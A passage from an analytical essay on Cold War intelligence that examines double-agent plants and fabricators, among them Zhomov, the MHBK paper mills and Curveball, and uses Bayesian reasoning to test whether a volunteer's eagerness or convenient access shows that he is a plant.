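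The CIA's own figures on Moscow's double agents count reports rather than people. In 1995 the agency admitted that over eight years it had issued 35 highly classified reports based on information from double agents, and another 60 based on sources it suspected Moscow of controlling. One plant could have supplied many of these reports, so their number is a poor guide to how many plants there were. It is more useful for judging the damage, because some of the false information reached three presidents.

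The Soviet case fits premises 1 to 3 better than the Cuban one. Fischer says the CIA had little success recruiting Soviet citizens directly and so relied on walk-ins, which made it more vulnerable to double agents such as Zhomov. In Cuba's case, the CIA approached people who travelled abroad, and the Cubans prepared travellers for this. Both opponents seem to have put their plants wherever the CIA was looking for sources.

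### Western plants

Western services sent plants too, though Begoum thought in 1962 that Americans were "especially unversed" in provocation. But in *Meeting with Agents*, a paper for its officers, Soviet military intelligence accused its opponents of sending fabricators and walk-ins to compromise Soviet missions. It also believed that American counterintelligence was directing allied services' efforts.

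The Interpreter's notes on the 1971 textbook cover about 16 suspected plants, whom the instructors attributed to the American, British, West German, Italian and other services. Most of them met their target at a reception, through work or through a friend. Only two, Albert and "Mertens", came to an embassy as strangers. Mertens asked the Soviet embassy in Bern to finance a new West German political party. These are teaching cases, so they may not be typical, but they suggest that an officer who refuses to see walk-ins will still meet plants through social and work contacts.

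Some of these people are hard to classify. In 1969 a woman whom the instructors call "Gretta" met a Hungarian intelligence officer at a reception in London and told him she was a typist at the West German embassy. When he showed no interest in the papers she typed, she said she could get a job at the foreign ministry in Bonn if he wanted. Much like a walk-in, she offered her services before he asked for them, but she left him to make the actual proposal. Surveillance later showed her meeting a West German security official.

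The longest operation in the notes took place among prisoners of war. In autumn 1943 a man calling himself Lieutenant Guber of the German army surrendered to Soviet troops. He helped expose underground fascist groups in his labour camp, and in 1950 Soviet intelligence began training him for secret work in West Germany. It then checked his past and did not find his name in the student ration lists of the university he claimed to have attended. Guber confessed that the British had captured him in Africa, trained him and sent him to the Soviet front to surrender. The instructors thought the British had counted on the large number of prisoners to make him look natural. A confession in Soviet custody at that time is poor evidence, but his absence from the ration lists suggests that he was lying about something.

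Some of the agents the CIA ran against Soviet services had not started out as plants. In most of the cases behind its 1960 guide, a hostile service had recruited a genuine agent who later volunteered to the CIA. Lobster's *Secret Contenders*, a review of the memoirs of the former CIA officer Melvin Beck, reports that agents in Mexico City, where Beck handled double agents, usually contacted the CIA themselves, often because they were afraid of losing the chance to travel to the United States. So even a complete list of American double agents would overstate the number of plants, and neither the CIA's guide nor the Soviet textbook gives a total.

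### How common plants are

Opponents clearly do send plants to pose as volunteers. It's much harder to say what share of a recruiter's volunteers are plants, because the figures from these cases cover only double agents or their reports, not the genuine volunteers who came to the same recruiter.

Aspillaga and Wolf say that nearly all or all of the CIA's agents in their countries were under hostile control. Their claim covers only agents the CIA had taken on, and in a police state the share under hostile control can become very high even if few of them began as plants. Suppose the CIA takes on 20 genuine agents and five plants. Over the years, the local security service catches 18 of the genuine agents, imprisons nine and turns the other nine. Of the 16 agents still working, 14 (88%) are under hostile control, although only 20% of the people the CIA took on were plants.

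A 1971 study by Burton Gerber, a CIA case officer, is the closest thing to a check on the base rate of plants. Gerber reviewed the sources and volunteers whom Angleton had condemned as provocations and concluded that most were probably genuine. Orleans thinks Gerber was right. If so, plants were a minority even among people already under suspicion. But a good plant looks genuine in the files, so Gerber may have missed some. Angleton also suspected nearly every Soviet volunteer, so his suspicion was weak evidence that any one of them was a plant.

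No service has published what share of all its volunteers were plants. To calculate it, a service would need records of everyone it had turned away and would have to know which of them an opponent had sent.

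## Fabricators who sell invented secrets

A fabricator can work without the backing of an opposing intelligence service. He can start as soon as he knows what somebody wants to buy, which is usually easy to work out. Anyone living near the Hungarian border in 1950 could guess that the Americans wanted to know about the army on the other side, and a fabricator can learn the details of what a buyer wants from the buyer's own questions.

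The fabricator also needs the buyer to pay before checking the story, so that he has his money by the time it is disproved. Competition between buyers makes early payment more likely, because a buyer who spends a month on checks may lose the source to one who pays today. If one buyer does reject him, he can try the next.

### The paper mills

These conditions existed in Germany and Austria after 1945. Western services badly wanted news from behind the Iron Curtain and had few ways of getting it. CIA's *Persons From All Spheres of Influence*, a draft chapter of a declassified history, describes Munich as a crossroads for Europe's refugees and a centre of intelligence operations, so sellers and buyers lived in the same city. Some émigré groups said they still had networks at home and offered reports from them. American officials came to call these groups *paper mills* if they produced reports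 without the sources to back them up.

One of the mills was the Association of Hungarian Veterans (MHBK in Hungarian), led by András Zákó, who had once run Hungarian military intelligence. Baráth (2023) writes that the association worked with British, American and French intelligence, and describes former Hungarian soldiers stranded abroad, most with no civilian trade.

Cold War Vignettes' *The Golden Years of Intelligence Entrepreneurship in Austria and Germany, Part Two* (2022) shows the group looking for more customers. In February 1951 Ladislas Faragó, a journalist who advised the American-backed station Radio Free Europe, told a US Air Force general that Zákó had an underground organisation to offer. The general said he would look into it. Faragó then spent two days with Zákó in Munich. According to Faragó, Zákó offered the station 400 couriers who would travel into Hungary for information,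 and was willing to kidnap anyone the station suggested.

The station had not authorised any of this, but in April Faragó described the plan to two CIA officers posing as Air Force representatives, who believed that he spoke for the station. They reported that it seemed to have "unlimited funds but a limited number of capable personnel", and expected business to be good for Austria's "intelligence factories". Such a buyer is close to ideal for a fabricator, because it has plenty of money and few people able to check what it buys.

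A CIA staff study of February 1952, quoted in Cold War Vignettes, found very little to support the offer. Zákó's intelligence chief had said that the group had no organised sources in Hungary and no regular way of communicating with anyone there. Zákó admitted that he could reasonably depend on at most nine people in the country. Couriers aren't the same as resident sources, but it's hard to see why nine contacts would have needed 400 couriers.

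The study concluded that the group's reports came entirely from interviews with refugees or from clever rewriting of published material, with some invention added. This was a good method because many of the facts would have been true. A refugee had walked past the barracks, and the newspaper had mentioned the new factory. The lie was mainly about where the information came from and how recent it was, so a buyer who checked the facts against other reports might well find that they agreed.

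Scoop's *Why The CIA Reads The Internet* repeats reports that European con men sold Soviet newspaper articles as secret intelligence to the CIA and to the Gehlen Organization, West Germany's intelligence service at the time. The CIA officer James Lilley learned that Chinese agents had cheated his office with embellished articles from provincial newspapers.

It is unclear how much of the West's reporting on Eastern Europe came from paper mills. The CIA's verdict on the MHBK covers only one group's output, and even that group had some genuine sources at first. According to an abstract reprinted in Cold War Vignettes, the MHBK and similar groups lost most of their good sources, and communist security services penetrated the groups. By the mid-1950s US intelligence had cut the groups off and taken over the good sources that remained. A buyer could therefore get invented reports, old news, occasional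 honest reports and an opponent's false information from the same group.

### A shared list of sources

The obvious way to stop a fabricator from going from one buyer to the next is for the buyers to compare notes. In June 1952, as a memo titled CIA's *Paper Mills, Fabrications, and Source Control* (1952) records, the agency's offices agreed on draft regulations for the problem. The following month a committee of the main US intelligence agencies approved a plan to share information about their sources. The papers collected in CIA's *Interagency Source Registry* (1957) set out how this would work:

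1. Each agency would send the CIA a description of its foreign sources.
2. The CIA would check every description against its files.
3. If a source turned out to be a known or suspected fabricator, the CIA would tell the agency using him and send a summary to the others.
4. If he might go on selling, it would issue a report "burning" him, meaning that it would denounce him to US agencies and, where necessary, to friendly foreign services.

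The list was also meant to reveal when two agencies were using the same person. A fabricator with two customers can appear to confirm his own story. Suppose an analyst thinks a claim has a 20% chance of being true, and that a report of it is three times as likely to arrive if the claim is true as if it is false. One report raises the chance to 43%. A second, independent report would raise it to 69%. If the second report comes from the same man through another agency, the chance should stay at 43%, but the analyst can't know the two reports share a source unless somebody has compared the agencies' sources.

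The agencies found it hard to agree on the details. A 1953 proposal would have limited access to the list to four CIA employees. An agency that dropped a fabricator would also have been asked to list every report based on his information, so that readers could discount them. The agencies didn't approve the proposal, and the CIA revived the idea only in 1957. The FBI, the Atomic Energy Commission and the Joint Staff then said they did not expect to take an active part.

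The committee approved a new version in May 1957. Agencies withheld their sources' names and submitted a date of birth, a place of birth, the country where the source was based, a file number and a status code. If two entries had the same birth date and birthplace, the register alerted both agencies. Withholding names protected honest sources, but a fabricator could presumably avoid a match by lying about his birthday. An agency could also read the evidence against a suspected fabricator and use him anyway, and the register could do nothing about a fabricator whom nobody had caught.

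### Curveball

The best-known fabricator of recent times is the Iraqi chemical engineer whom US intelligence code-named Curveball. He came to Germany as an asylum seeker, and German intelligence heard his story through the asylum system, so a rule against people who walk into embassies would not have excluded him.

Demand was easy to see in Curveball's case too. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* recounts that UN inspectors had left Iraq in 1998 and that spy agencies were desperate for new sources on its weapons. Curveball told the Germans that Iraq had built a fleet of mobile laboratories to make biological weapons undetected. The Germans passed his information to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), a Pentagon agency, which sent out almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The number of reports could make the evidence look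 stronger than it was, because they all depended on whether one man was telling the truth.

The CIA had no direct access to Curveball during this time. Its analysts read an American version of a German account of what he had said, so they couldn't watch him answer or ask him unexpected questions. In October 2002 US agencies moved from saying that Iraq could have biological weapons to saying that it had them. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), from an official inquiry into the failure, found that the claim about mobile laboratories had been instrumental in this shift and rested primarily on Curveball. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq had biological weapons and the means to produce more. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, that claim also came mainly from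 Curveball.

The WMD Commission called it "a major failure in operational tradecraft" that the DIA's human intelligence service had not even tried to validate Curveball's reporting. Signs of trouble had appeared well before the October 2002 estimate, but they pointed to unstable behaviour more than to dishonesty, and the analysts discounted them. This is partly understandable, since an unstable person can still have seen a weapons laboratory, but the signs should have led someone to check. The Commission also blamed analysts' tendency to believe what fitted their theories. That tendency favours a fabricator who guesses what the buyer already thinks over an honest source who contradicts it.

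Five senior officials of Germany's foreign intelligence service told Drogin and Goetz (2005, *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*) that they had warned the Americans that Curveball never claimed to have made germ weapons or to have seen anyone else make them. They said the CIA and the Bush administration had exaggerated his account. German intelligence had its own reputation to protect by then, but if the officials were right, some of the false information came from the American side.

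One check did take place before the war, and Curveball passed it. *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), says the weapons expert Milton Leitenberg noticed an odd statement in the Commission's report that American contractors had tried out the design Curveball described and found that "it works". FAS traces the statement to a message that an aide to the CIA's deputy director wrote in December 2002. It isn't clear what the contractors did. Even if the design worked, that shows only that Curveball could describe a working laboratory, which a competent chemical engineer might manage without ever having seen one.

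The CIA first questioned him in March 2004, a year after the invasion. A declassified slide on the National Security Archive's website lists the evidence against him: scientists and engineers in Iraq denied knowing about any mobile weapons programme, the suspect sites were not laid out as he had described, and his behaviour under questioning suggested that he was lying. The CIA and the DIA concluded that he was a fabricator and warned the other agencies, much as the 1952 plan had proposed. Investigators found no trace of mobile production facilities.

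The first two checks needed access to Iraq, which the Americans didn't have before the war. The third needed only access to Curveball, who had been in Germany throughout.

### Fabricators and plants compared

Curveball and Zhomov both fooled the CIA, but for very different reasons. The table describes typical cases, and individuals vary.

| | Fabricator | Plant |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Money, permission to stay in a country, or importance | Whatever the opponent wants, such as identifying officers or passing false information |
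| Quality of information | Invented, or reworked from newspapers and other people's stories | Often true and sometimes secret, with something important held back |
| Response to payment | Produces more of whatever sold last time | Takes the money to look normal, but can deliver only what the opponent releases |
| Behaviour under questioning | Has to make up new details, which may contradict old ones | Can tell the truth about most things, and has had coaching |
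| Effect of exposure | Loses a customer and looks for another | The opponent loses a channel, but may gain a scandal or make the recruiter distrust genuine volunteers |

Asking for original documents stops mainly fabricators, because they usually can't supply them and plants can. Following a volunteer to see whom he meets might expose a plant, as it did with "Gretta", but a fabricator would pass this test because he has no secret employer to meet.

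The invented pool of 100 volunteers contains 20 genuine ones, ten plants and 70 fabricators. If following people catches eight of the plants and no fabricators, 92 people remain, and the share who are genuine rises only from 20% to 22%. If examining documents instead catches 63 of the fabricators and no plants, 54% of those left are genuine, but plants outnumber fabricators. With both checks, 29 people remain and 69% of them are genuine. These figures assume that neither check turns away anyone genuine, which is optimistic, since many honest people can't get a document out of the building.

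### Paying only for results

A common-sense reply is that the recruiter should pay only for information that turns out to be true. Fabricators would then earn nothing and give up.

Paying for intelligence can work when the buyer can inspect what is delivered. According to an index's summary of *Cash on Delivery*, a 1973 article by Robert Petchell in the CIA's in-house journal, CIA officers in Laos offered tribesmen cash for persuading North Vietnamese soldiers to defect, or for abducting them. The officers wanted to learn how the enemy's forces were organised. They could see whether a tribesman had brought a soldier, so he could hardly have invented one, though he might have brought the wrong man. They would still have needed to check what the soldier told them.

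Secrets are harder to inspect. The recruiter pays for them largely because he can't find out for himself, and the harder a fact is to check, the more he needs a source. The fabricator and the genuine volunteer from the entry rule can illustrate how this affects payment by results. Costs and risks came to 50 units for the fabricator and 400 for the genuine volunteer. Suppose the reward for a report is 1,000 units and the recruiter can check only one report in ten. True reports always pass the check, while invented ones pass one time in five by luck.

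If the recruiter pays for every report he can't disprove, the fabricator gets paid 92% of the time. The fabricator can expect 920 units for 50 units of effort, so he carries on.

If the recruiter pays only after confirming the report, the fabricator gets paid 2% of the time. His expected payment is 20 units, so he gives up. But the genuine volunteer gets paid only 10% of the time, so his expected payment is 100 units, and he does not come forward either.

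To bring the genuine volunteer back, the recruiter would have to raise the reward above 4,000 units, but fabricators return once it exceeds 2,500. This is because a genuine report costs eight times as much to supply as an invented one, but the check makes it only five times as likely to earn payment. If invented reports passed one time in 20 instead of one in five, a reward of 5,000 would attract the genuine volunteer but not fabricators. Payment by results therefore needs a more accurate check. Checking more reports with the same poor test would let the recruiter offer smaller rewards, but fabricators would still return at a lower reward than genuine volunteers would.

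These sums also treat a one-in-ten chance of 5,000 units as equal to a certain 500. A man who may go to prison for delivering the report might well prefer the certain 500, especially if he needs money now to get his family out. Curveball's claims about Iraqi sites took about four years to check.

The recruiter also has to decide what counts as a result. Paying by the report gets him more reports, and paying for accuracy rewards a paper mill that copies carefully from a newspaper. He would have to pay for accurate information that he couldn't have got elsewhere, and to recognize it he would need to know what the provincial papers had already published.

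Plants can pass even a good version of this test, in which case the recruiter will be paying for feed material.

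## What eagerness and unsolicited access reveal

According to premise 4 of the argument, eagerness and unsolicited access are more common among false volunteers than genuine ones. But every volunteer's access is unsolicited, so unsolicited access can't help a recruiter tell the two apart.

Eagerness might, but people use the word for several kinds of behaviour:

- *persistence*: trying again after a refusal or no answer
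- *haste*: pressing for a quick deal or quick payment
- *boasting*: making a lot of one's job and access
- *readiness to do anything*: offering to take on whatever the recruiter wants
- *a ready-made plan*: arriving with a time, place or method for making contact

A volunteer can show some of these signs without the others. Zhomov offered to spy straight away and had a complete contact plan, but he was in no hurry to leave. He told the CIA that he wanted to live in America and was saving his most sensitive information until he got there, yet he never asked when the CIA would get him out. Orleans counts this lack of urgency as a significant warning sign.

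### What the Soviet services looked for

In Serov's experience, callers who wanted money usually brought a lot of documents and talked freely about themselves to make a good impression. Blackmailers were rude and delivered ultimatums. Provocateurs boasted. An officer may find it hard to tell a boastful provocateur from a talkative man who wants money and may have real secrets to sell.

Serov's officers were also wary of too much detail. In August 1960 a man calling himself Konrad Loezel told an assistant attaché in Vienna that he ran a travel bureau in Nuremberg and sat on the defence committee of the Bavarian parliament. He also said he had an accomplice in a NATO fighter squadron and could supply the formula of a secret new material. The officers were suspicious because he offered so much, so they asked for more details, and he became confused.

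The notes in The Interpreter contain a longer list of signs from the Soviet instructors of 1971. They told officers to watch for a contact who:

- is pushy, talks too much or asks too many questions about the officer's private life
- seems willing to do anything the officer wants
- keeps asking for new assignments when he hasn't carried out the old ones
- is too bold and careless about security
- offers information that quickly loses its value
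- tries to make the officer dependent on him or indebted to him
- contradicts himself about his past, or changes the subject when it comes up
- is nervous or unusually agitated

The instructors added that a plant is very cautious at first, when he expects officers to be checking him. With both caution and boldness on the list, an officer can find grounds to suspect almost anyone, unless he pays attention to which comes first. The instructors seem to have meant caution followed by pushiness. Nervousness is probably a weaker sign, since genuine volunteers are committing treason and have good reason to be nervous.

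The item about assignments is more useful because it compares what someone says with what he does. "John", a journalist whom a Polish officer met at a reception in Ankara, said he was about to travel around the Middle East and could carry out tasks there. When the officer gave him one, John said his trip had been cancelled. The officers checked him again, and new information identified him as a CIA agent.

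"Gretta", the embassy typist who offered to find a job in Bonn, showed several of the signs. She told the Hungarian officer, Janos, that she had broken with her wealthy parents. She acted as if she were attracted to him and was disappointed that he was married. She also passed on a few items that she said came from the ambassador's coded messages. Her insistence and broad hints made the officers suspicious, so they were following her when she met the West German security official.

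The officers used Gretta's eagerness well, as a reason to check her, and the check produced the evidence. Following someone takes some time and effort but does a genuine volunteer little harm if nobody notices, so a fairly weak sign can justify following a volunteer even if it can't justify turning one away.

### Serov's 29 callers

Serov described 29 approaches in enough detail to sort them by his own verdicts. The last column of the table shows how many of the volunteers kept trying without encouragement.

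| Serov's verdict | Cases | Persistent |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 11 | 1 |
| Invented or worthless offers | 5 | 3 |
| Plants, or probably plants | 5 | 2 |
| Unresolved | 8 | 5 |

The genuine group includes people with valuable documents and people who wanted to help but had little to offer, such as an American soldier with no access to secrets. Three of the unresolved cases (Loezel, a test pilot called U, and the "lieutenant" with the typing exercise) were almost certainly false, but Serov did not determine in what way. The other five might have been genuine. One of them offered to sell information by shooting two arrows with notes attached into the courtyard of a Soviet mission.

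Among Serov's cases, persistence was more than four times as common in the plants as in the genuine volunteers. These figures are much too weak to use as a likelihood ratio, because there are only five plants and Serov chose his cases to teach officers about mistakes. The cases also can't give the base rate of genuine volunteers, since by his own account most of the people who regularly came to Soviet embassies brought nothing of value.

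A bigger problem is how he identified the plants. He called one letter to the embassy in Stockholm a clear provocation without mentioning any check on the writer. He suspected a man called P, and another who came a few weeks later, largely because they made tempting offers to an officer who had already attracted counterintelligence's interest. If officers label people as plants because they seem too keen, the people they label will turn out to be keen.

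Serov mentioned evidence from outside the approach itself in only two of the five cases. In the first, an Italian had offered his services to one Soviet official after another at receptions, then moved on to the Czech military attaché. A waiter warned the attaché that the Italian worked for the police. In the second, another Italian telephoned to arrange a meeting, and Soviet watchers found counterintelligence officers all around the meeting place. The officers' presence doesn't prove that the caller was a plant, because they could have learned of the meeting by listening to the embassy's telephone. Serov gave that explanation himself when counterintelligence cars appeared near a luggage locker that a possible volunteer, R, had mentioned on the telephone.

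R may not have belonged to any of the usual groups. In 1956 he left the locker key in a Soviet mission's mailbox, then telephoned to ask whether anyone had used it. In a note to Serov's paper, its American editors wrote that a similar locker in Washington held wiring diagrams for an electronic device. Their likely suspect was a former employee of an industrial company whom they considered mentally ill.

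The "genuine" label is uncertain too. Serov based it mostly on the value of the documents, which an opponent could have supplied, and on the officers' impressions. He raised this possibility himself about an American who sold a Top Secret document for fifty dollars, writing that counterintelligence might sacrifice several important papers to compromise Soviet officials.

Even with these doubts, the cases are useful for showing that the same behaviour can come from very different people:

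| Behaviour | Plants and suspected plants | People Serov considered genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | The Italian at the receptions went from one official to the next. | "Mun" kept sending reports for months without a reply. |
| Haste | The Stockholm letter-writer wanted 1,600 kroner left at a checkroom by 4.30 on a Saturday afternoon. | M, who sold NATO documents, wanted a large sum immediately for the first one or two. |
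| Boasting | P offered information that he implied nobody had received before. | D said he could produce Top Secret documents at any time, and later brought two. |
| Readiness to do anything | Gretta offered to move to Bonn and work at the foreign ministry. | A 22-year-old Scandinavian wanted to help in any way he could. |
| Ready-made plan | P proposed detailed arrangements for a meeting far out of town. | X, who had already delivered secret documents, asked to hand over the next ones out of town. |

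The out-of-town meetings are especially hard to tell apart. Serov thought that X was sensibly avoiding a second visit to a house that counterintelligence might be watching, and that P was luring an officer into a trap. Both readings seem reasonable, but they depend on the officers also knowing that X had already taken the risk of delivering valuable documents and that P had delivered nothing.

D's claim about his documents must also have sounded like a boast at first. He had brought nothing with him, wouldn't give his real name and asked for a very large sum. An officer can tell a boast from an accurate description only by checking the claim.

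### How being ignored makes people persistent

Serov's cases give a distorted count of persistent volunteers, because a volunteer can try again only if the recruiter has refused or ignored him. X, M and D got a hearing the first time, so they had no chance to show whether they would have persisted. Serov's one clear example of a persistent genuine volunteer was a man his officers had handled badly.

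Between April and August 1959, a Soviet embassy received reports by post signed "Your friend Mun". Each gave a different address in a town that Soviet representatives could not visit. The first reports were of no interest, but valuable documents followed. The officers weren't sure where he lived, so they waited. In October Mun wrote again, gave his full name and real address, and asked whether his letters were arriving. An officer eventually met him, but the embassy broke off contact without telling him why. Mun then came to the Soviet mission in person with valuable material.

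Someone who saw only that last visit might well have taken Mun for a plant, because he was a stranger who had turned up uninvited, carrying secrets and wanting attention. Serov blamed the officers, who he thought had forced Mun into a risk he would otherwise have avoided.

Gretta became pushier in a similar way. Janos ignored her hint about the documents she typed, so she had to make a better offer. Mun and Gretta both tried harder because nobody had responded, although Serov considered one genuine and surveillance exposed the other.

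The Soviet engineer Adolf Tolkachev approached the CIA five times without success, according to David E. Hoffman. The Moscow station feared a KGB trap and was under orders to stop its operations with agents. The agency considers Tolkachev genuine, though Fischer considers him a plant.

What persistence reveals about a volunteer depends on the recruiter's policy. If he hears everyone out on the first day, few genuine volunteers will have any reason to come back uninvited, and those who do may deserve a closer look. If he ignores everyone, he will get to know only the persistent volunteers, whether genuine or false.

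### What eagerness adds to the odds

Suppose a recruiter can recognise eagerness reliably and knows that, in the invented pool of 100 volunteers, 60% of the genuine ones and 80% of the plants and fabricators are eager.

| | Genuine | Plants | Fabricators | Total | Share genuine | Share plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20 | 10 | 70 | 100 | 20% | 10% |
| Eager | 12 | 8 | 56 | 76 | 16% | 10.5% |
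| Hesitant | 8 | 2 | 14 | 24 | 33% | 8% |

An eager volunteer has a 10.5% chance of being a plant, barely above the 10% for the pool as a whole. Plants are a little more likely to be eager than genuine volunteers are, but most of the pool are fabricators, who are just as eager as plants. An eager volunteer has a 16% chance of being genuine, compared with 20% for the whole pool.

Hesitation is more informative here because it's rarer. A hesitant volunteer has a 33% chance of being genuine, but a recruiter who listened only to hesitant people would lose 12 of his 20 genuine volunteers.

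Now suppose he has screened out all the fabricators, leaving 20 genuine volunteers and ten plants. A plant is half as likely as a genuine volunteer, so the odds are 1 to 2. *Bayes' rule*, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is simple when written in odds:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

80% of plants and 60% of genuine volunteers are eager, so the likelihood ratio for eagerness is 80/60, or 4/3. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/2 by 4/3 gives 2/3, or two plants for every three genuine volunteers among those who are eager. Eagerness therefore raises the chance that a volunteer is a plant from 33% to 40%. That increase might justify an extra check, but an eager volunteer is still more likely to be genuine.

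Eagerness would have to be a much stronger sign to show that an eager stranger is *probably* a plant. Even if all ten plants were eager, the conclusion would hold only if fewer than ten of the 20 genuine volunteers were eager too. In the full pool, which includes the fabricators, fewer than ten of the other 90 people could be eager. That seems very unlikely, since they all came to the embassy on their own initiative.

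An officer might reply that he looks at several signs together. If a volunteer is persistent, hasty, boastful and ready for anything, and has a plan, the officer could multiply five likelihood ratios. If each ratio were 4/3, the chance that the volunteer is a plant would rise from 33% to 68%.

This is correct only if the signs are independent within each group, meaning that a genuine volunteer who shows one is no more likely than other genuine volunteers to show the next. But the signs often have a common cause. D was heavily in debt from gambling, which explains why he asked for so much money, was often in a hurry for it, and threatened to stop working for the Soviets unless they paid. An officer who treated these as separate reasons for suspicion would count D's debts three times.

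### Access that fits too well

Recruiters also worry about a volunteer who has exactly what they need, like the man from the missile office in the opening example. This worry is separate from the one about eagerness, because he would have had the same access if he'd been reluctant.

A close fit between a volunteer's access and the recruiter's needs can be a much stronger sign of a plant than eagerness, if the opponent knows what those needs are. Suppose only one of the 20 genuine volunteers works in the missile office, but the opponent has given five of its ten plants jobs or stories that connect them with it. A volunteer connected with the office then has a five in six (83%) chance of being a plant.

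Two things could weaken this result. First, the opponent may not know what the officers want. If its plants were no more likely than genuine volunteers to come from the missile office, the fit would not be evidence of a plant. Second, people with good access may be more likely to volunteer, because they know they have something to sell. If five of the genuine volunteers came from the missile office instead of one, the chance of a plant would fall to 50%.

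The officers should therefore ask how the opponent could have learned about the gap. Any country would like a source in its rival's missile programme, so the opponent needs no inside knowledge to offer one. It is more worrying if a volunteer offers something the officers have mentioned only to one doubtful agent. In 1987 the CIA wanted to find out why it had lost so many Soviet agents, and the KGB almost certainly knew this because it had arrested them.

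Orleans writes that Zhomov was perhaps the KGB counterintelligence officer the CIA would most have wanted as a source. He was not too senior, plausibly had access to the answers and could get close to CIA staff without attracting attention. Some people at the agency thought he was too good to be true. Orleans points out that a very good source can also be genuine, but thinks such a source always calls for closer scrutiny.

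A close fit can be a good reason for suspicion, but it also makes officers want to believe. Orleans suggests that "the hunger", officers' term for their desire for a spectacular success, may help explain why the CIA wasn't harder on Zhomov.

P's approach suggests that an opponent can also tailor an offer to a particular officer. P telephoned a Soviet mission on a Sunday in 1958, when the man on duty was an intelligence officer whom counterintelligence had been paying attention to. The officer's chief told him to listen but promise nothing. The officer agreed to a meeting anyway, and his chief cancelled it. Serov thought the opponent knew who was on duty and that this man would find the offer hard to resist.

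### Plants who wait for an approach

An opponent that expects recruiters to distrust eager strangers can use Begoum's stake-out instead of sending them. It looks at its target country as the recruiters would, signs up some of the citizens who would attract them most, and waits for the recruiters to approach those citizens.

The people an opposing service chooses as plants don't have to show eagerness or volunteer their access. When the recruiter has found them, studied them and made the first move, he may feel safer than he would with a walk-in.

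The opponent may waste time preparing people, because the recruiter may choose someone else. If the opponent prepares 20 people and the recruiter approaches two of them, the other 18 are never used. Begoum thought the method had a far better chance in places like Africa, where foreign services had recruited less intensively. In Europe, services had probably approached most people with good access several times already.

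The FBI used a more active version with Joseph Cassidy, a US Army sergeant, instead of just waiting for Soviet officers to notice him at work. In 1959 it had him play volleyball at a YMCA in Washington as bait, according to a *Washington Post* review excerpted in Extreme Juxtaposition's *Operation Shocker (nonfiction)*. Kirkus Reviews, summarising the journalist David Wise's book about the operation, says he met his Soviet handlers at a volleyball game.

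Cassidy worked against the Soviets for more than twenty years. Publishers Weekly's *Cassidy's Run* (2000), another review of Wise's book, says he posed as a money-grubbing traitor and handed over both genuine and false information. Soviet officers had met many real volunteers who wanted money, including D and M, so a sergeant who was keen to be paid would not have seemed unusual.

Serov headed the GRU when it fell for the deception. His paper on walk-ins came out in 1962, three years after the volleyball game. While he was teaching his officers to examine strangers who came to the door, they were already dealing with a plant who had reached them another way.

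According to Kirkus Reviews, the FBI wanted to identify Soviet spies, study their methods and keep them too busy to recruit real agents. The spies' questions also revealed gaps in their knowledge. An opponent that learns of these gaps can choose its next plant to fit them.

The publisher, Penguin Random House, says the operation drew in ten Soviet spies and passed Moscow more than 4,500 pages of classified documents, including formulas for nerve gas. Two FBI agents died in a plane crash while following one of the spies. The publisher also says the operation could have spurred Moscow to develop a more powerful nerve gas.

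The FBI later used a similar idea against Russian intelligence officers in New York. OODA Loop reports that an undercover agent posed as an analyst at an energy company and let the Russians "recruit" him. He gave them binders of supposed industry analysis with listening devices hidden inside, which they took into their offices.

These cases show that opponents use plants who wait to be approached, but not that they do so because recruiters suspect eager volunteers. Begoum's method is attractive for other reasons too. For example, a recruiter who thinks he picked an agent himself may be reluctant to admit that the agent is a plant.

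### When reluctance becomes suspicious

Plants who do volunteer can also adapt by acting less eager. "Jack", a West German journalist, never pushed himself forward in his meetings with East German intelligence. The officers formed a good impression of him, and the information he brought was accurate. They learned he was a plant only when West German intelligence found out about people the officers had asked him to investigate. John, the journalist in Ankara, at first refused payment, and only later said that his wife's illness had used up his savings.

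If such behaviour becomes common, recruiters may come to distrust reluctant volunteers too. The next table shows when that distrust would make sense. It uses the pool without fabricators, where 12 of the 20 genuine volunteers are eager and eight are hesitant, and varies only the behaviour of the ten plants.

| Plants who act eager | Chance that an eager volunteer is a plant | Chance that a hesitant volunteer is a plant |
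|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 40% | 20% |
| 6 of 10 | 33% | 33% |
| 4 of 10 | 25% | 43% |

When six of the ten plants act eager, they match the rate among genuine volunteers, and the recruiter learns nothing from eagerness or hesitation. If the opponent has too many plants hesitate, as in the last row, hesitation becomes suspicious and eagerness becomes reassuring.

If eagerness makes a recruiter more suspicious of a volunteer, its absence should make him less suspicious. In the first row, 20 people are eager and ten are hesitant, and the average of their chances, weighted by group size, is still 33%. A recruiter who becomes more suspicious in both cases should either have started out more suspicious or stop treating the behaviour as evidence.

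A recruiter could still reasonably distrust both very eager and very reluctant volunteers, as long as he trusted those in between more. Perhaps a volunteer who offers everything on the first day and one who has to be coaxed for a year are both more likely to be plants than one who is keen but careful. But the recruiter would need evidence for this, and the opponent could then tell its plants to be keen but careful.

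Serov's officers made a mistake of this kind with K, a security-service employee who came to a Soviet embassy in an African country in 1961. K wouldn't give his name or talk in the embassy. When he met an officer in town, he gave his name very reluctantly, and the officer concluded he was a provocateur. By Serov's rule, a well-disposed person tries to hide his identity, so K's reluctance should have counted slightly in his favour. Headquarters overruled the officer and ordered another meeting. K provided useful information at two of the next three meetings, although this doesn't prove he was genuine.

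A plant who acts reluctant does run some risk, because the recruiter may lose interest. The notes in The Interpreter describe a Czech officer in Latin America who was getting to know "Armando", who worked in insurance and was slow to agree to meetings. When Armando finally promised some material, two colleagues went to the meeting place instead of the officer and found counterintelligence watching it. The officer then said he was too busy to meet. Armando telephoned him repeatedly at home and at work, and a few days later came to the embassy with "secret materials" that nobody had asked for.

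Armando's service may have wanted results quickly, which would explain why he gave up his reluctance so soon. Other services could wait longer. Begoum credited the Soviets with patience, and Zhomov usually made contact with the CIA only about once a month.

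## Evidence that a plant cannot cheaply supply

An opponent can easily have a plant act eager or reluctant, so a recruiter learns more from evidence that is hard to fake. The standard theory of such evidence comes from economics, and its first example was job applicants.

### Spence's job market

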